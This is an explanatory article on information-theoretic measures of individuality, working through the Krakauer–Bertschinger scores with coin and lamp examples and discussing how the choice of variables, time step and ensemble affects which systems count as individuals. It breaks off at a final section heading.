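# Information-theoretic measures of individuality across levels of organization

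## The problem, and the information theory it needs

Information-theoretic measures of individuality quantify how well a part of the world carries information about its own state forward in time. They are meant to determine which collections of matter count as single things and where each one ends, questions that most of biology treats as already answered. The best-known measures come from *The information theory of individuality*, in which Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) set out to find individuals in a stream of measurements without first looking for a cell membrane, a genome or an act of reproduction.

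The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Biological Individuals* cites two historians, Scott Lidgard and Lynne Nyhart, who collected twenty-three criteria for individuality from two hundred years of literature. Some biologists define an individual by where the immune system distinguishes self from non-self, some by a membrane around a set of chemical reactions, and others by descent from one fertilised egg or by what natural selection acts on. These criteria roughly agree for a rabbit, but they disagree for much of the living world.

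### Where the usual criteria come apart

A virus particle holds a largely inert genome that codes for only a small fraction of the proteins a new virus needs. The host cell supplies the rest, so most of the working virus is host. Yet the virus replicates, adapts and keeps an identity distinct from the cell around it. Its genome may also be spread across several cells. The faba bean necrotic stunt virus has eight genome segments, each in its own particle. Sicard, Pirolles and colleagues (2019), in *A multicellular way of life for a multipartite virus*, labelled pairs of segments with fluorescent dyes and found that they mostly sat in different cells, so hardly any single cell held the whole genome. Virologists had long assumed that infection required all eight segments in the same cell. Of the cells containing the segment for the virus's coat, about 40% also contained the segment for replication,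 but nearly 85% contained the protein that the replication segment encodes. Either the protein or its RNA template was evidently moving between cells.

The parts of an ant colony are easy to identify, but the whole is hard to define. In many species most workers never reproduce, so a criterion based on replication excludes most of the colony. Krakauer and colleagues add that the colony as a whole does not replicate either. That is arguable, since young queens leave to found new colonies, but it does not undermine their main point that the colony lasts and adapts because a reproducing minority and a working majority depend on each other. Shared ancestry is no better a criterion. In *One mother for two species via obligate cross-species cloning in ants*, Juvé, Lutrat and colleagues (2025) found that queens of the harvester ant *Messor ibericus* produce males of two species, their own and *Messor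 structor*, whose lineages split more than five million years ago. The queens need *structor* sperm to make workers, and all 164 workers whose genomes the team analysed were first-generation hybrids.

A different difficulty arises with the human body, where it is unclear what to count. *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) estimates that a 70 kg man has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, so more than half of the cells are bacterial. The bacteria weigh 0.2 kg, or 0.3% of the body's mass. The older ratio of ten to one, which still circulates, comes from a single rough calculation from the 1970s. *All That Glitters Ain't Gold*, a 2025 review of beliefs about gut microbes, keeps the revised figures. The human cells cannot be identified by the presence of a human genome, because some 25 trillion of them are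 red blood cells, which have no nucleus. None of these figures establish whether the bacteria are part of the person.

### Persistence as the criterion

Krakauer and colleagues take such cases as a sign that biologists have been relying on proxies for individuality. A membrane is one way to hold a system together, so a definition based on membranes will miss systems that hold together in other ways. They compare identifying individuals to separating figure from ground in a picture, where outlining the object also means deciding what belongs to the background. The ideal user of their method is a visitor to an exoplanet who can take measurements but doesn't know what kind of life to expect.

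On their account, such a visitor should look for aggregates that "propagate" information from their past into their future. An observer who knows the current state of a rabbit can predict a great deal about its state in a minute, even though it exchanges air and water with its surroundings. Knowing the positions of the molecules in a litre of air reveals almost nothing about where they will be a minute later. If the information that a system passes forward is close to the maximum possible, Krakauer and colleagues count this as evidence that the system is an individual.

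They also hold that individuality comes in degrees, so that one process can have more of it than another; that it can arise at any level of organization; and that individuals can contain other individuals. On the matter of degree, Chris Kempes, a physical biologist at the Santa Fe Institute who was not part of the project, told Quanta Magazine, in *What Is an Individual?*, that the question about viruses should be "How much individuality does a virus have?" Allowing any level of organization admits many candidates, and Krakauer's list in the same article runs from cells and tissues to companies, cities, artificial intelligence and theories. Because individuals can be nested, "environment" has no fixed meaning. An organelle's environment is the cell, the cell's is the body, and the body's is the population, so an ant and its colony can both be individuals.

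Maxwell Ramstead, then at McGill University, objected to this breadth in Quanta Magazine. He argued that a definition that fits any system equally well needs something more to distinguish organisms from hurricanes, namely an account of how an individual maintains its own boundary. Krakauer and colleagues partly concede this. They want their measurements to detect vortices, as a form of individuality that the environment imposes, but they also write that distinguishing living from non-living systems will require some account of self-correction, which their equations do not contain. A high score is evidence that a pattern persists, but not that the system works to maintain it.

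### From viruses to a general theory

The idea that a living thing is a persisting pattern dates back at least to Georges Cuvier, who described life as a vortex in the early 1800s, but the attempt to measure it began with viruses. Krakauer and Zanotto (2009) called viruses "chimerical individuals" in *Viral individuality and limitations of the life concept*, a book chapter that the later papers cite as a 2006 work. They used "autonomy" for the information that a system's state carries about its next state. A second measure of autonomy, which first excludes whatever could have been predicted from the environment, came from 2008 work by Bertschinger, Olbrich and others.

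Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) brought the two together in a preprint also titled *The Information Theory of Individuality*. The preprint already contained most of the theory, including the exoplanet, the degrees and the nesting. It mentioned only in a footnote the distinction between the information that system and environment each provide separately and the information that only the two provide together. The 2020 paper gave this distinction more attention and added a worked example with a pair of two-state units. The group also revised its view of colonies, which it tied to the difference between two of its scores in 2014 and to just one of those scores in 2020.

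In 2020 the proposal had not yet been put to use, and Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers were nowhere near having practical algorithms. Since then, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, have computed the scores for groups of species in a simulated ecosystem, and *Community First Theory* (May 2026) has applied informational measures to living *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) keeps the aim but replaces the mathematics, partly to handle exact copies. Such copies cause no difficulty for a measure applied to one candidate at a time.

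### Entropy and mutual information, with coins

The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon, who asked in 1948 how much of what a sender transmits reaches a receiver. The two can be telephones, or a parent and its offspring. Krakauer and colleagues treat the sender and receiver as the same system at two moments. S is the system's present state, S′ is its next state, and E is the present state of its environment.

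Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the system can be in several states s, each with probability p(s), then

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has zero because its outcome is certain. A boulder whose measured state never varies likewise has no entropy, so it has no information to carry forward and scores zero as an individual, however long it lasts. What counts as variation depends on the set of histories the observer considers, which is one reason the choice of that set matters so much.

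Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that knowledge of another removes:

I(S′;S) = H(S′) − H(S′|S),

where H(S′|S) is the average uncertainty about S′ that remains once S is known. Suppose a coin lies on a table and each second someone turns it over with probability one in ten. Over a long run it shows heads half the time, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Anyone who can see the coin now faces only the one-in-ten chance of a turn, which is worth 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits. It would be a full bit if someone tossed the coin once and then left it alone, and zero if someone tossed it afresh every second. An equivalent formula, H(S) + H(S′) − H(S,S′), uses the joint entropy of the pair and gives the same result here: 1 + 1 − 1.47. This form also makes plain that mutual information is symmetric, so on its own it says nothing about which variable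 influences which.

Now put a second coin beside the first. Each second someone sets it to the face that the first coin showed a second earlier. Treat this second coin as the system and the first as its environment. The system's present face again tells 0.53 bits about its next face, exactly as before, although it has no memory of its own and merely trails a neighbour that does. To see the difference one needs conditional mutual information, which asks what a variable adds when a third is already known:

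I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E).

This is zero for the copying coin, because the first coin determines the copy's next face and the copy's present face adds no further information about it.

The chain rule ties these quantities together. Everything that system and environment jointly tell about the system's next state splits into two parts, and it does so in either order:

I(S,E;S′) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E).

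One can credit the system first and give the environment what is left, or do the reverse. Both orders give the same total but can divide it differently. The table gives the shares in bits for the two coins above and for a third example, which shows how lopsided they can get. In the third, someone tosses the environment coin afresh each second, and the system coin next shows heads if the two current faces differ and tails if they match. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or, and Krakauer and colleagues mention it in 2014 as the standard case in which neither part predicts anything alone.

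| System | Total | S alone | then E adds | E alone | then S adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that someone occasionally turns, environment irrelevant | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Coin that copies its neighbour | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin under the exclusive-or rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The individuality scores are terms in this split. Much of the argument over them concerns the second and third rows, where it matters which variable is credited with information first.

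### The model of system and environment

The scores are based on a simple model of a system and its environment, each with a finite set of possible states. At each step, the system moves to a new state s′ with probability φ(e,s;s′) and the environment moves to e′ with probability ψ(s,e;e′), so both probabilities depend on the present states of both. Given a starting distribution μ over pairs of states, the probability of any history is μ for the first pair times one φ and one ψ for each step after it. With two coins, the mechanism is fully specified by eight numbers, which give each coin's chance of showing heads next for each of the four combinations of present faces. For the copying coin, φ gives heads with certainty whenever the neighbour shows heads, while ψ gives the neighbour a nine-in-ten chance of staying as it is.

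The model makes two assumptions that real data can violate. First, the present states contain everything relevant to the next step, so the earlier past can affect the next step only through them. For example, if a cell reacts to yesterday's temperature, some variable inside or outside the cell must record that temperature. Second, the two sides update independently of each other within a step, so the model cannot represent interactions that happen faster than the observer samples.

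Krakauer and colleagues note that one can recover φ and ψ from the probabilities of the observed process. This holds only for the combinations of states that occur. For example, if nobody ever turns the first coin over, the second coin, which copies it, always matches it. One then cannot tell from a record of any length whether the second coin copies the first or stays put regardless.

### The steps of a measurement

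To apply the measures, a researcher needs repeated measurements of the same quantities over time, such as chemical concentrations, positions or the firing rates of neurons. The work then runs in this order:

1. Choose the variables, the interval between measurements and the set of histories that supplies the probabilities, and divide the variables provisionally into system and environment.
2. Compute the individuality scores for that division.
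3. Check how far the environment still adds to the prediction, and separate what system and environment each reveal from what only the two reveal together.
4. Find out by intervention, where possible, which of the dependencies are causal.
5. Estimate how far the scores could be artefacts of having too little data.
6. Move variables across the boundary and repeat, in search of the division that best marks off an individual.
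7. Do the same at other levels, for cells and tissues or for species and groups of species, and put the scores on a common scale.
8. Follow the individuals through time, including through the moments when they copy themselves, divide or merge.

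## Choosing the variables, the time step and the set of histories

Before computing a score, an analyst has to choose what to measure, how long to wait between measurements, and which histories to take the probabilities from. Changing any of these choices can change whether the analysis finds an individual, even if nothing in the world has changed. Two lamps can illustrate this.

### Two lamps that swap states

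An electrician wires two lamps so that once a second each takes on the state the other was in. Let a be the left lamp and b the right lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Then

a′ = b and b′ = a.

At the start someone tosses a fair coin for each lamp. After that nothing is random.

Suppose the left lamp is the system and the right lamp is its environment. The left lamp's next state, a′, is the right lamp's present state, which is independent of the left lamp's present state, a, so I(a′;a) = 0. The entire bit of information about the left lamp's next state comes from the right lamp. If individuals carry information about themselves forward in time, neither lamp is an individual.

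A second observer ignores the separate lamps and records only whether they differ. This variable, d, is 1 if exactly one lamp is on and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two states cannot change d, so d′ = d. Since d starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, it carries one bit forward at every step. The number of lit lamps never changes either, and it carries more information forward. It is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so an observer who records it preserves 1.5 bits at every step.

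The description of the environment matters too. If the left lamp is still the system but its surroundings are described by d instead of b, no information is lost, because a and d together determine b. The left lamp's next state now follows the exclusive-or rule, so it will be on if exactly one of a and d is 1. The lamp's present state adds nothing to a prediction made from b, but it adds a full bit to one made from d. Changing the description therefore moves I(S′;S|E) from its minimum to its maximum, even though the lamp and the wiring are the same.

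Renaming the states, for example by writing 0 for "on" and 1 for "off", doesn't change any of the scores. *Individuality from information and intervention*, which compares theories of individuality, classes the measures of Krakauer and colleagues as unaffected by such renaming but dependent on the choice of variables.

Trying every partition into system and environment does not solve the problem, because a partition only sorts the measured variables into two groups. In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues propose to pick arbitrary partitions and keep only those that pass a strict test. An analyst who has measured a and b can try each lamp as the system this way and will never find d. The joint state of two lamps can answer seven different yes-or-no questions, and "is the left one on?" and "is the right one on?" are only two of them. Three others have answers that persist perfectly: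 whether the lamps differ, whether both are on, and whether both are off. With ten lamps there are more than 10³⁰⁷ such questions, too many to try.

### The time step

If the observer looks every two seconds instead of every second, the lamps have swapped states twice between observations, so each is back in its starting state. The left lamp now predicts itself perfectly, scoring 1 bit, and the right lamp adds nothing. The data look like two separate lamps that never change. The score is 0 again at three seconds and 1 bit at four. The interval therefore determines whether the analyst reports two self-sufficient individuals or none.

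Most natural systems are less extreme, but the interval still matters. Over a short enough time, almost any system can be predicted from its own current state because it has barely changed. Even the air molecules that are unpredictable after a minute are still close to their old positions after a billionth of a second. Almost no system remains predictable in this way over a very long time, so the interval has to suit the process under study.

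Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, face the same choice with a related measure. They ask how much of a system's information about its surroundings it needs to go on existing. They imagine randomly swapping the surroundings of many systems and checking later whether the systems fare worse. Rocks moved to other fields crumble no faster over a year. Birds that have hidden food and are then moved to a strange forest are more likely to die within a year, because their memories no longer lead them to the food. After only a second, the move would have made no difference to the birds either. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest intervals between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

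When an instrument's readings cover overlapping intervals, they can share information even if the events being measured are independent. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every second and the instrument records the number of heads in the last two tosses. Successive readings have one toss in common, so the mutual information between them is 0.25 bits, all of it produced by the recording method. Any moving average has the same effect, as does a fluorescent marker that lingers after the event it marks. Comparing readings far enough apart that they share no raw data avoids the problem.

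### The set of histories

The ensemble is the set of possible histories used to calculate the probabilities. The model of Krakauer and colleagues specifies the ensemble through the starting distribution μ.

A lamp with a jammed switch is perfectly persistent, but its score depends on which rooms are included. Across many rooms, with the lamp stuck on in half of them and stuck off in the rest, an observer can learn everything about the lamp's next state from its present one, and the score is 1 bit. Within a single room the lamp is always on, say, so it scores 0, like the unvarying boulder.

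The swapping lamps give an even stranger result. The table shows mutual information between successive seconds, in bits.

| Histories that supply the probabilities | Left lamp | Whether the lamps differ |
|---|---|---|
| Many histories, with a coin toss for each lamp at the start | 0 | 1 |
| One long history that starts with one lamp on | 1 | 0 |
| One long history that starts with both lamps on | 0 | 0 |

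In a history that starts with one lamp on, the left lamp alternates between on and off, so its present state determines its next one. The lamps always differ, so d has zero entropy. An analyst with one long record would classify the left lamp as an individual and reject d, while an analyst with many short records would do the opposite.

The two kinds of data agree when the system is ergodic, meaning that a single history eventually visits every state as often as the ensemble does. Occasional errors in the wiring would make the pair of lamps ergodic, because they would eventually move it from one pattern to another. But if a lamp errs once in a million steps and the record covers only a thousand steps, the record will almost certainly show only one pattern.

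A genome's score depends on which histories are included. A bacterium's genome hardly changes during its life, so a record of one bacterium gives the genome a score near zero. In a population with many different genomes, the same DNA carries forward much of what distinguishes one bacterium from another. But pooling samples can also mislead. If half the samples come from a warm dish and half from a cold one, any quantity that depends on temperature will predict itself because it reveals which dish it came from, and its score will reflect the persistence of the dish.

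### Revealing individuals or making them

Krakauer and colleagues describe their measures as filters or lenses. Some filters bring out a coordinated pattern in a stream of measurements and others remove all the signal, much as an infrared camera shows patterns that visible light misses. Krakauer told Quanta Magazine that he imagines a kind of microscope for watching information move forward in time. On this view, individuals exist whichever variables are chosen, and a bad choice only hides them. Martin Biehl, who works at the Tokyo company Araya on identifying agents in artificial systems, asked in the same article why people feel sure they are not missing "tons of hidden individuals".

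A standard theorem supports part of this view. Let X be the full state of the world under study and f(X) any cruder variable that one can compute from it. Then

I(f(X′);f(X)) ≤ I(X′;X).

No choice of variables can show more persistence than the full state. Two coins tossed afresh every second have zero persistence however their faces are combined. The persistence of d therefore comes from the wiring, not from the observer's choice of variables. But the theorem limits only the total, which is 2 bits for the two lamps. A theory of individuals still has to determine which variables count as the carriers of those bits.

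The comparison with infrared is also weaker than it looks. A thermometer can confirm a hot spot in an infrared image, but there is no second instrument for confirming an individual, because Krakauer and colleagues deliberately leave membranes, genomes and reproduction out of the theory. The remaining test is whether the procedure recovers cases that biologists already accept, and they do intend to ask which familiar categories, such as cells and organisms, it identifies. Recovering them would be good evidence for a choice of variables when studying familiar kinds of life, but much weaker evidence on an exoplanet.

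*A coarse-graining account of individuality* (Bourrat, 2023) takes the more modest position that an individual is a coarse-grained summary of smaller things that still allows good predictions, and that levels of individuality are primarily levels of description. Coarse-graining means replacing detailed variables with fewer or cruder ones, as in rounding a list of numbers or shrinking a photograph.

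Bourrat's test compares two ways of making the same forecast. One can predict what every cell in a population will do and then summarise the result, which he calls a truthful prediction, or summarise first and predict from the summary alone, which he calls a projected prediction. The difference between the two is the error δ. If δ stays below a threshold θ, one may treat the groups in the summary as individuals. Bourrat writes δ as a plain difference, but the test only makes sense with its absolute value.

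In his illustration, he groups twelve moving cells into four groups of three. In one population, the cells of a group head in the directions 240°, 220° and 200°. Their average is 220°, and no cell is more than 20° away from it, so little is lost by treating the group as one larger thing with one heading. In another population, the corresponding cells head towards 350°, 240° and 80°. Their average is about 223°, which is 143° away from one of the cells. This average also depends on the choice of variable. If 350° is written as −10°, which is the same direction, the average becomes about 103°. The group fails the test under either convention, but its average heading changes by 120°.

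Although the detailed prediction is more accurate, Bourrat justifies summarising by the resources it saves, a consideration he takes from work by Libby and colleagues on lichens. With a budget of 100 operations, a simulation of ten entities that don't interact can run for 10 steps, at one operation per entity per step. If two groups stand in for the ten entities, it can run for 50 steps, which would have taken 500 operations in full detail. Detailed measurement can also be impractical. Experimenters who study how bacteria evolve towards multicellular life often measure whole colonies because measuring each cell would take too long, and probing the parts of a tightly integrated organism can alter it. When the detailed description is impractical, only the summary yields predictions. Bourrat thinks this is an important reason why biologists treat organisms as real things, and he calls their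 status "quasi-ontological".

This explains biologists' practice well, but it makes individuality depend on the resources researchers have. A faster computer or a gentler microscope could make a detailed description practical, which would weaken the reason for treating the group as a thing even though the group itself had not changed. Bourrat can accept that, since he describes his account as pragmatic. Krakauer would find it harder to accept because, according to Quanta Magazine, he wants a metric based on the system's intrinsic dynamics.

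### The objection that the analyst decides

The sceptic argues that d has as good a claim to be a basic variable as b. Defining d as "whether a and b differ" doesn't make it artificial, because someone who starts with a and d would define b by the same rule, as "whether a and d differ". Eberhardt (2016) discusses the general problem in *Green and grue causal variables*. Peter Spirtes had shown that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well and can be translated into each other, which suggests that no set is the correct one. Eberhardt extended this result to linear structural equation models, a widely used class in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

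Suppose that two coins on a table trade places every second, and let a and b be the faces showing on the left and on the right. The equations are the same as for the lamps, but most people would now say that the individuals are the coins and that a and b are the wrong variables. An observer who marked one coin with a dot of paint could follow it and obtain the full bit. The corresponding variable for the lamps reads the left lamp at even seconds and the right lamp at odd seconds. It also scores a full bit, so the scores do not distinguish the two cases, although only the coins move.

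### Prediction, robustness and intervention as tie-breakers

One response is to base these choices on predictive success. Krakauer and colleagues concede that an analyst can know few of the right variables and timescales in advance, but they expect the search for individuals to support some of them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the division into system and environment, the timescale and the starting distribution as "subjective" choices of the scientist. As a more "objective" method, they suggest choosing whichever ones maximise the measure.

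This does not work for plain persistence. The pair of lamps scores 2 bits and beats everything else, as the full state always will. Dividing each score by the variable's entropy removes the advantage of size, but then the pair, the count of lit lamps and d all tie at 1. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure avoids this problem because it concerns the information a system has about its environment, and the whole world has no environment. However, maximising over starting distributions changes the question. If jammed lamps are on in nine rooms out of ten, their actual score is 0.47 bits, but the maximum is 1 bit, for an imaginary building in which half of them are on. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret the maximising distribution as the one a system is "best fit for". This is useful to know, but it describes what a system could do in some world and may reveal little about the world it is in.

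Another reply is to trust only individuals that are still identified when the variables, time step or set of histories change. Bourrat gives a good reason for this, using the example of cells swimming towards food at the four corners of a dish. Neighbouring cells climb the same gradient and move together, so they look like parts of one organism. If one measures a different trait, such as how the cells respond to light from the centre, the apparent groups may disappear. A real multicellular organism should still be identified as one individual for many traits, over a range of time steps and in different states of the environment. *Individuality from information and intervention* similarly grades the splitting of one individual into several by the width of the range of thresholds over which the split persists.

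Checking robustness is a good way to expose accidents, but it does not always identify a single best option. Suppose each lamp copies the other wrongly one time in twenty, independently of the other lamp's errors. The scores in bits are then as follows.

| Seconds between measurements | Left lamp | Whether the lamps differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

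The score for d never drops to zero, so d ranks first if one judges by the worst case. The left lamp scores higher at every even interval, because an error in either lamp can upset d, while the left lamp's state passes through only one lamp at a time. An analyst who cares about long-range prediction and can choose the interval would prefer the left lamp. Any analyst has to decide how to weigh the intervals and which alternative choices an individual must survive to count as robust.

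The most promising reply is to use variables that one can change separately. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a similar rule, adopted by many researchers on causation, that a variable is suitable as a cause only if an intervention on it is well defined. The usual example of a variable that fails this rule is total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL. In this example, the two have opposite effects on heart disease. The essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* explains that studies that change people's diets therefore seem to contradict each other about whether cholesterol is harmful, but agree once LDL and HDL are treated as separate variables. More data would not resolve the ambiguity, which remains even without confounding or random error.

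The variable d has the same defect. Flipping either lamp changes d, but only flipping the right lamp reverses the left lamp's next state, so "changing d" has no definite effect on the left lamp. This seems to favour a and b, but only if the control panel has a separate switch for each lamp. An electrician could instead install a panel on which one switch reverses both lamps, changing a but not d, and the other reverses only the right lamp, changing d but not a. With this panel, a and d are the variables that one can set separately.

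*CITRIS* (2022), a paper on recovering causal variables from sequences of observations, gives a similar example. A ball moves freely inside a box and jumps to another box only when someone intervenes. Its location can be described by a single position or by two variables, the box and the place within the box. If the intervention changes only the box, the two-variable description isolates what the intervention acts on, but if it also changes the place within the box, the single position is the right variable.

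Some variables cannot be changed separately. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. Nobody can change only their hours of work, and if someone works less and exercises more, it is unclear which of the two they intervened on. The same difficulty affects any survey of microbes that reports each species as a share of the total, because one share cannot rise unless another falls.

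*Individuality from information and intervention* acknowledges that what one can set independently "is not determined by information", so the analyst has to specify it at the outset. Its results hold under many changes of description, but no measure of this kind could remain unchanged under an arbitrary recoding of the whole world's state, since such a recoding erases the division into parts. Fixing variables by intervention is still an improvement, because it replaces the analyst's decision with a physical fact about switches, valves or genes that another laboratory can check. However, someone who can only observe an exoplanet cannot apply this method.

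The dispute is thus narrower than it first appears. Once someone has fixed the variables, the interval and the ensemble, the true score is no more a matter of opinion than a speed is once someone has fixed a frame of reference. But physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another by an exact rule, whereas a score of 0 for the left lamp gives no hint that d would score 1. "This is an individual" is therefore an incomplete claim until the analyst reports the choices behind it:

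- what each variable physically records, including any averaging over time and any fixed total that ties variables together;
- the scores at several intervals, both odd and even multiples of the shortest one, and all longer than any averaging window;
- whether the probabilities come from one long record or from many, how the starting states arose, and what conditions differed between records;
- the entropy of each variable beside its score, so that readers can tell a variable that lost its information from one that had none to carry;
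- the scores for other defensible sets of variables, such as sums and differences of the measured ones, with the full range and not only the best result;
- which of the variables someone has managed to change without changing the others, and by what means.

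## Computing the three individuality scores

Once an analyst has fixed the variables, the time step and the set of histories, the scores follow from the chain rule, which splits what system and environment jointly tell about the next state in two ways. If the system gets credit first, its share is organismal individuality, A\*, and what the environment then adds is environmental determination, nC. If the environment gets credit first, its share, I(S′;E), has no name as a form of individuality, and what the system then adds is colonial individuality, A. Written as differences between entropies, the three scores are

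- A\* = I(S′;S) = H(S′) − H(S′|S)
- A = I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E)
- nC = I(S′;E|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,E)

and since both splits have the same total, A\* + nC = A + I(S′;E). No score can be negative or exceed H(S′), so a system with two states never scores more than 1 bit. A\* and nC always add up to the total. A and nC need not, because they come from different splits and can count the same information twice.

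### What the scores are for

Krakauer and colleagues intend A\* to identify organisms. A well-adapted organism shares information with its surroundings, acquired through learning or evolution, and also holds much private information. A\* includes both. For example, a bare tree in December will almost certainly still be bare a week later. The cold weather also predicts this, but A\* includes all the information that the tree's current state provides about its future state.

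A excludes information that the environment already provides. It includes the system's private information and any information available only to an observer who knows both the system and its environment. Krakauer and colleagues associate A with colonies and microbes, which they say share little information with their surroundings and hold together by continually interacting with them. In Quanta Magazine, Krakauer gives the examples of an ant colony and a spiderweb, which he describes as "partially scaffolded" by their environment.

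A high nC is supposed to indicate a structure driven from outside, such as a vortex that forms in a fluid because of a temperature gradient. Krakauer gave Quanta Magazine the example of a tornado, which dissipates when the temperature and moisture are wrong. He thought the first life on Earth was probably of this type too.

### The scores for four simple rules

Suppose the system and environment are independent fair bits. The table gives the scores, in bits, for four rules that determine the system's next state.

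| The system's next state | I(S′;E) | A\* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is its own present state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| is the environment's present state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| is the exclusive-or of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| is a fresh coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lamp with a single push-button follows the exclusive-or rule. Each second, someone presses the button with probability 1/2, and each press switches the lamp from on to off or from off to on. Knowing only the lamp's current state, or only whether the button is pressed, leaves the next state equally likely to be on or off, so H(S′|S) = H(S′|E) = 1 and A\* = 1 − 1 = 0. Knowing both determines the next state, so H(S′|S,E) = 0. Hence A = 1 − 0 = 1 and nC = 1 − 0 = 1, although S and E together provide only 1 bit of information about S′. The lamp preserves its past in the sense that someone with a record of every press could work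 back from its present state to its original one. Without that record, the present state doesn't help predict the next one.

In the table, a system that merely keeps its own state has the highest possible score both as an organism and as a colony, so the two categories do not exclude each other. This system also has nC = 0. Krakauer and colleagues write that a system with minimal nC is completely insensitive to its environment and therefore neither organismal nor colonial in form, but by their definitions such a system can have the highest possible score for both.

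### Two coupled units

The worked example in the 2020 paper replaces these strict rules with tendencies. System and environment are two units, each of which is in state −1 or +1. The system's next state s′ has probability

p(s′|s,e) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2s′(δ + αs + βe + γse))),

where the e in the product terms is the environment's state and the e being raised to a power is the usual constant, 2.718. The environment follows a formula of the same form with its own parameters, and both units update at the same moment.

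When the sum in the inner brackets is zero, both next states are equally likely. A sum of 1 makes +1 about 88% likely, and a sum of 2 makes it about 98% likely. Negative sums favour −1 to the same extent. The parameter δ is a constant bias, which is zero in everything that follows. The self-coupling α pushes the system towards its current state, β towards the environment's state, and the interaction γ towards the product se, which is +1 when the two units match and −1 when they differ. This product is the exclusive-or rule with its outputs reversed, which doesn't affect the scores.

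Take α = 1, set the system's other parameters to zero, and let the environment be random, so that it takes either state with probability one half at each step. A system at +1 feels a push of +1 and stays there with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88. A system at −1 stays put with the same probability. Neither state has an advantage, so over a long run the system spends half its time in each, and H(S′) = 1. An observer who knows the present state still faces the 12% chance of a change:

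H(S′|S) = −0.88 log₂ 0.88 − 0.12 log₂ 0.12 ≈ 0.53.

So A\* ≈ 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. Because the environment has no effect, H(S′|E) is still 1 and H(S′|S,E) is still 0.53, so A ≈ 0.47 and nC = 0. If β is 1 and α is 0 instead, nC is 0.47 and the other two scores are 0. If only γ is 1, A and nC are both 0.47 and A\* is 0. Each parameter on its own therefore gives a noisy version of one of the rules in the table.

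### What happens when the parameters vary

Krakauer and colleagues computed the scores over a range of values for α, β and γ, starting with a random environment. Without the interaction term, they found both organismal and colonial individuality easiest to detect where α and β were high, but could not distinguish them there. The formula shows that α also has to exceed β. With α = 3 and β = 1, A\* is 0.92, A is 0.93 and nC is 0.01. Exchanging the two values gives 0.00, 0.01 and 0.93, because the system's next state then depends mostly on the random environment and retains almost no information about its previous state. When α and β are both 2, the two influences often oppose each other and the scores differ more, with A\* at 0.19 and A at 0.31. In a random environment, A can never be smaller than A\*, because the system and environment are independent and there is no overlap for A to leave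 out.

As γ rises, the difference between A\* and A grows. Colonial individuality becomes clearest at low α and β, where nearly everything that persists depends on the interaction between system and environment. Organismal individuality remains only where α is high. Environmental determination becomes almost indistinguishable from colonial individuality, as in the push-button lamp.

Krakauer and colleagues also report that γ lowers the system's entropy, but it does so only in combination with α and β. When α and β are zero, the system spends half its time in each state whatever γ is, and at γ = 5 the total information is very close to 1 bit. When all three parameters are 5, the system is almost never at +1 in the next step unless both units are at +1 now. A random environment soon breaks that condition, and the system then stays at −1, so over a long run it is at +1 in fewer than one step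 in ten thousand. It therefore has almost no information to carry forward, and all its scores are close to zero. This helps explain why, in the paper, total information is lowest at low α and β when γ is 0, but highest there when γ is 5.

In the other series of runs, the environment has memory. Its self-coupling is 2, so it keeps its state 98% of the time. The system does not influence the environment in either series. The table compares the two environments using long-run scores, in bits, calculated from the formula.

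| System's parameters (others zero) | Random: A\* | A | nC | With memory: A\* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 |
| γ = 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| α = 1, β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The second row, with high A\* and low A and nC, is the important one. Krakauer and colleagues found this combination wherever the system closely followed a persistent environment and γ was low. They interpret it as adaptation, in which information that used to flow in from the environment has become internal to the system.

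But a system with only β has no memory of its own. Its state depends on what the environment just did, as a weathervane's direction depends on the wind. When the environment changes at random, the system's current state doesn't predict its next one, and nC is 0.87. When the environment is steady, the system's state predicts its next state well, because the conditions that set it probably still hold, and the organismal score is 0.70. The scores differ even though the system works the same way in both environments. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) raises the general problem that the scores depend on how often each state occurs in the data, and proposes measuring the underlying mechanism instead.

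For the same reason, nC may be a poor detector of vortices. If the temperature gradient that drives a vortex changes slowly, most of its effect on the vortex's next state can be predicted from the vortex's present state. The environment then adds little information, so nC will be low and A\* high. Only a vortex in rapidly and unpredictably changing conditions would have the high nC expected from the theory.

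### Three kinds of individual, or three measurements of one thing?

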